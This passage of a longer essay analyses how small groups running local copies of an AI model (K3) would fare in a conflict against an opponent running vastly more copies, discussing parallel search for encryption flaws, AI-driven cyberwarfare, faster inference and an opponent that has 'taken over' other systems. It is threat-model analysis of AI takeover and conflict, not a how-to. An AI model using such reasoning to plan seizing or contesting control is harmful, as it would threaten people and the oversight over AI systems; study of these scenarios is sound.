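The advice, translations and help with repairs that holders got from their copies would be worth the same however many copies an opponent had. If K3 helps someone fix a pump, the pump still works when a data center elsewhere is running 50 million copies. For jobs like these, the holders need only enough capacity for their own use, which a few machines may provide.

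In a contest, the holders' computing capacity matters mainly relative to the opponent's. If both sides are looking for the same flaw in the holders' encryption, the holders need to find it first. A search the size of HAWK would take them one to three weeks on one B300 server, while an opponent with large data centers could run many such searches at once.

An opponent with 1,000 times as many copies wouldn't get 1,000 times as much useful work from them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a later model, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its research speeds up only about fourfold, because extra programmers help only to a limited extent and other parts of the work hold it back. The fourfold speedup is a forecast, but most research has some steps that extra workers can't speed up.

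Running more copies can also make up for a weaker model. At Epoch AI's exchange rate for tasks with easily checked answers, an opponent that used 1,000 times as many copies as the holders on the same problem would get results like those of a model trained with about 32 times as much compute. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so this is roughly a two-year lead. When answers are hard to check, the gain stops at the equivalent of about ten times the training compute, or a lead of less than a year and a half.

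Hacking is one of the easier tasks to check, because an attempt either works or doesn't. Officials in AI 2027 regard running thousands of copies in parallel as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, since the copies could find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. The holders would be at their greatest disadvantage here, though they could avoid part of the contest by disconnecting important machines from the internet, which uses no tokens.

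An opponent could also use its hardware to make each copy faster. Servers with speculative decoding have run K3 at about 420 tokens per second for one user. At that speed, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 40 minutes, compared with 19 hours on the home cluster. The *Compute Forecast* calculates that in 2027, 1,000 of its predicted chips could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. In a fast-moving conflict, an opponent that could revise its plans every 40 minutes would have a big advantage over people who needed most of a day, and adding slow clusters wouldn't help them catch up.

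A small group can still do well in some contests. Holders who want to keep a hospital running or hide a few servers don't have to outperform the opponent at everything. The opponent may also not use many of its copies against them, since it might need most of them for research or to run whatever else it had taken over. The holders can't count on that, and their relative position would get worse as the opponent trained better models. A defense that barely worked in the first month might fail a year later against the same number of copies.
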